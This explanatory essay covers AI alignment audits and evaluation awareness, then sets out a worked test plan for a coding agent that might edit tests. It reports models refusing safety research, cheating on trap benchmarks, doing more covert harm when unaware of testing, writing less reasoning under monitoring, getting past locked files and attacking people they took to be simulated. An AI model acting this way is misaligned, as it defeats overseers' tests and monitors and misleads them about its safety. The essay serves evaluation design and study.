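Replayed conversations show how a model behaves in ordinary use. In an alignment audit, testers instead put the model in unusual situations where it might misbehave. They can automate most of this work with other models. One plays the user and the surroundings, such as a company's email system, and tries many variations on a situation. Another scores the transcripts for signs of deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. The developer then reports the results in the tested model's system card.

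An audit can reveal something its designers were not looking for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in the research. The auditors could notice the refusals because they were watching the models work. However, they had chosen the situation because someone was already worried about sabotage, and an audit is less likely to reveal a failure that occurs only in situations nobody thought to create.

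Developers use these audits to support broad safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about, based partly on its alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### When the model recognises the test

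That limitation has become more pressing. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on results that AISI published in December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

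Awareness that it may be in a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure how often it does by having an investigator use tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, this evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This criticism is fair, because the audit results are too favourable if recognising the test made the model more honest in those records, and too harsh if it made the model more reckless.

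In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. The results in the post by peralice are consistent with this. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a benchmark made of deliberate traps, about a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

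Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite pattern. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. For example, an agent that meets a locked file in a test might decide that it is supposed to get past the lock. The two patterns are compatible if models adapt to what they think testers want, which can be good behaviour in one test and persistence in another.

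The investigation of AISI's accident gives testers a reason not to dismiss bad results on the grounds that the model knew it was only a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has reasoned that the setting is simulated.

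More realistic tests are a partial solution. UK AISI used the open-source audit software Petri to build a tool that imitates real working environments. Deployment simulation also does well on realism. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all records from traditional tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". GPT-5.2 is older than the models in AISI's December results, so newer models may notice subtler clues.

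A realistic test also needs a grader that can see what the model is doing. To detect misaligned actions, OpenAI's grader reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI has found agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching. In a trial with public chat records, forecasts of misaligned actions were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The method may therefore still work if some of the readable reasoning is lost, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour it already tracks.

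### What a replay leaves out

A team that replays a thousand tasks with the model can measure how often it fails, which it can't do by deliberation. The hospital teams that used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) had to guess how often each failure would recur, and they guessed badly.

But this method needs records of realistic use and a trained model, which the reward has already shaped. To avoid relying on private records, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Replaying public chats is useful for outside auditors of a chatbot, but it would do little for the coding agent's team because old chats contain no projects to repair.

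Old conversations also reflect what people asked of the old model. If the new agent is more capable, customers may give it whole features to build instead of small bugs to fix, and the records will contain none of those longer jobs. A similar change had already caught OpenAI unprepared when people began to use ChatGPT for personal advice. A value-sensitive design (VSD) team that interviews customers about their plans could learn of the change before it appears in any log.

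Effects on people outside the conversation are just as hard to detect. The grader can judge whether the agent lied about a repair, but the conversation doesn't show the volunteers who have to sort through hundreds of automated changes to a public project, or the patients whose appointments disappear because of a faulty change. Teams can identify these people by asking VSD's question about indirect stakeholders, which doesn't require running a model.

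Deliberation also plays a part in the tests themselves. Except for failures the auditor discovers, the forecasts cover only those that someone has listed and described well enough for a grader to recognise. OpenAI therefore treats deployment simulation as an addition to its targeted tests, not a replacement for them.

### From a pre-mortem entry to a test

OpenAI built some of its tests from incidents that had already happened. The coding agent's team has had no incidents yet, so it starts with a pre-mortem, in which one engineer writes, "It changed the tests when it got stuck."

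That entry names a failure, but nobody could run it as a test. The team turns it into the following plan:

| Part of the plan | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Prediction | When the agent can't repair a bug, it edits an existing test so that the test passes. |
| Tasks | 1,000 tasks that the previous version attempted and failed during a trial with consenting customers |
| Set-up | Each project as it was at the time, in an isolated container with simulated network services |
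| Measure | A script compares the test files before and after, and a person reads every case in which one changed. |
| Threshold | No more than four altered tests in 1,000 tasks |
| Owner | A named engineer outside the product team, who can stop the launch |
| Repeat | After every retraining, and again on real use after release |

The team bases the threshold on the harm that failures would do. Suppose it expects 20,000 tasks a day, a tenth of them too hard for the agent. If the agent alters tests in 1% of those 2,000 hard tasks, customers will receive 20 false repairs a day. The team decides that this is too many, so it wants good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

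The team first considers running 300 tasks and allowing no altered tests. An agent whose true rate of altering tests is 1% would pass about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), but an agent with a true rate of 0.1%, which the team would release, would fail about 26% of the time. With 1,000 tasks and a limit of four altered tests, the first agent would pass about 3% of the time and the second more than 99%. The larger test makes both errors less likely, and most of the extra work is automated.

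A low count could also mean that the agent recognised the replay. The owner therefore runs the same script on hard tasks that the company's staff give the agent in their daily work. If the replay produces three altered tests per 1,000 tasks and daily work produces 12, the replay understates the rate by a factor of four. The team postpones the launch, because 12 is well above its limit, and looks for whatever let the agent recognise the replay.

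The script can't detect code that works only for the test inputs. The team needs a second entry for that, with its own measure, such as running each repair on inputs the agent has never seen.
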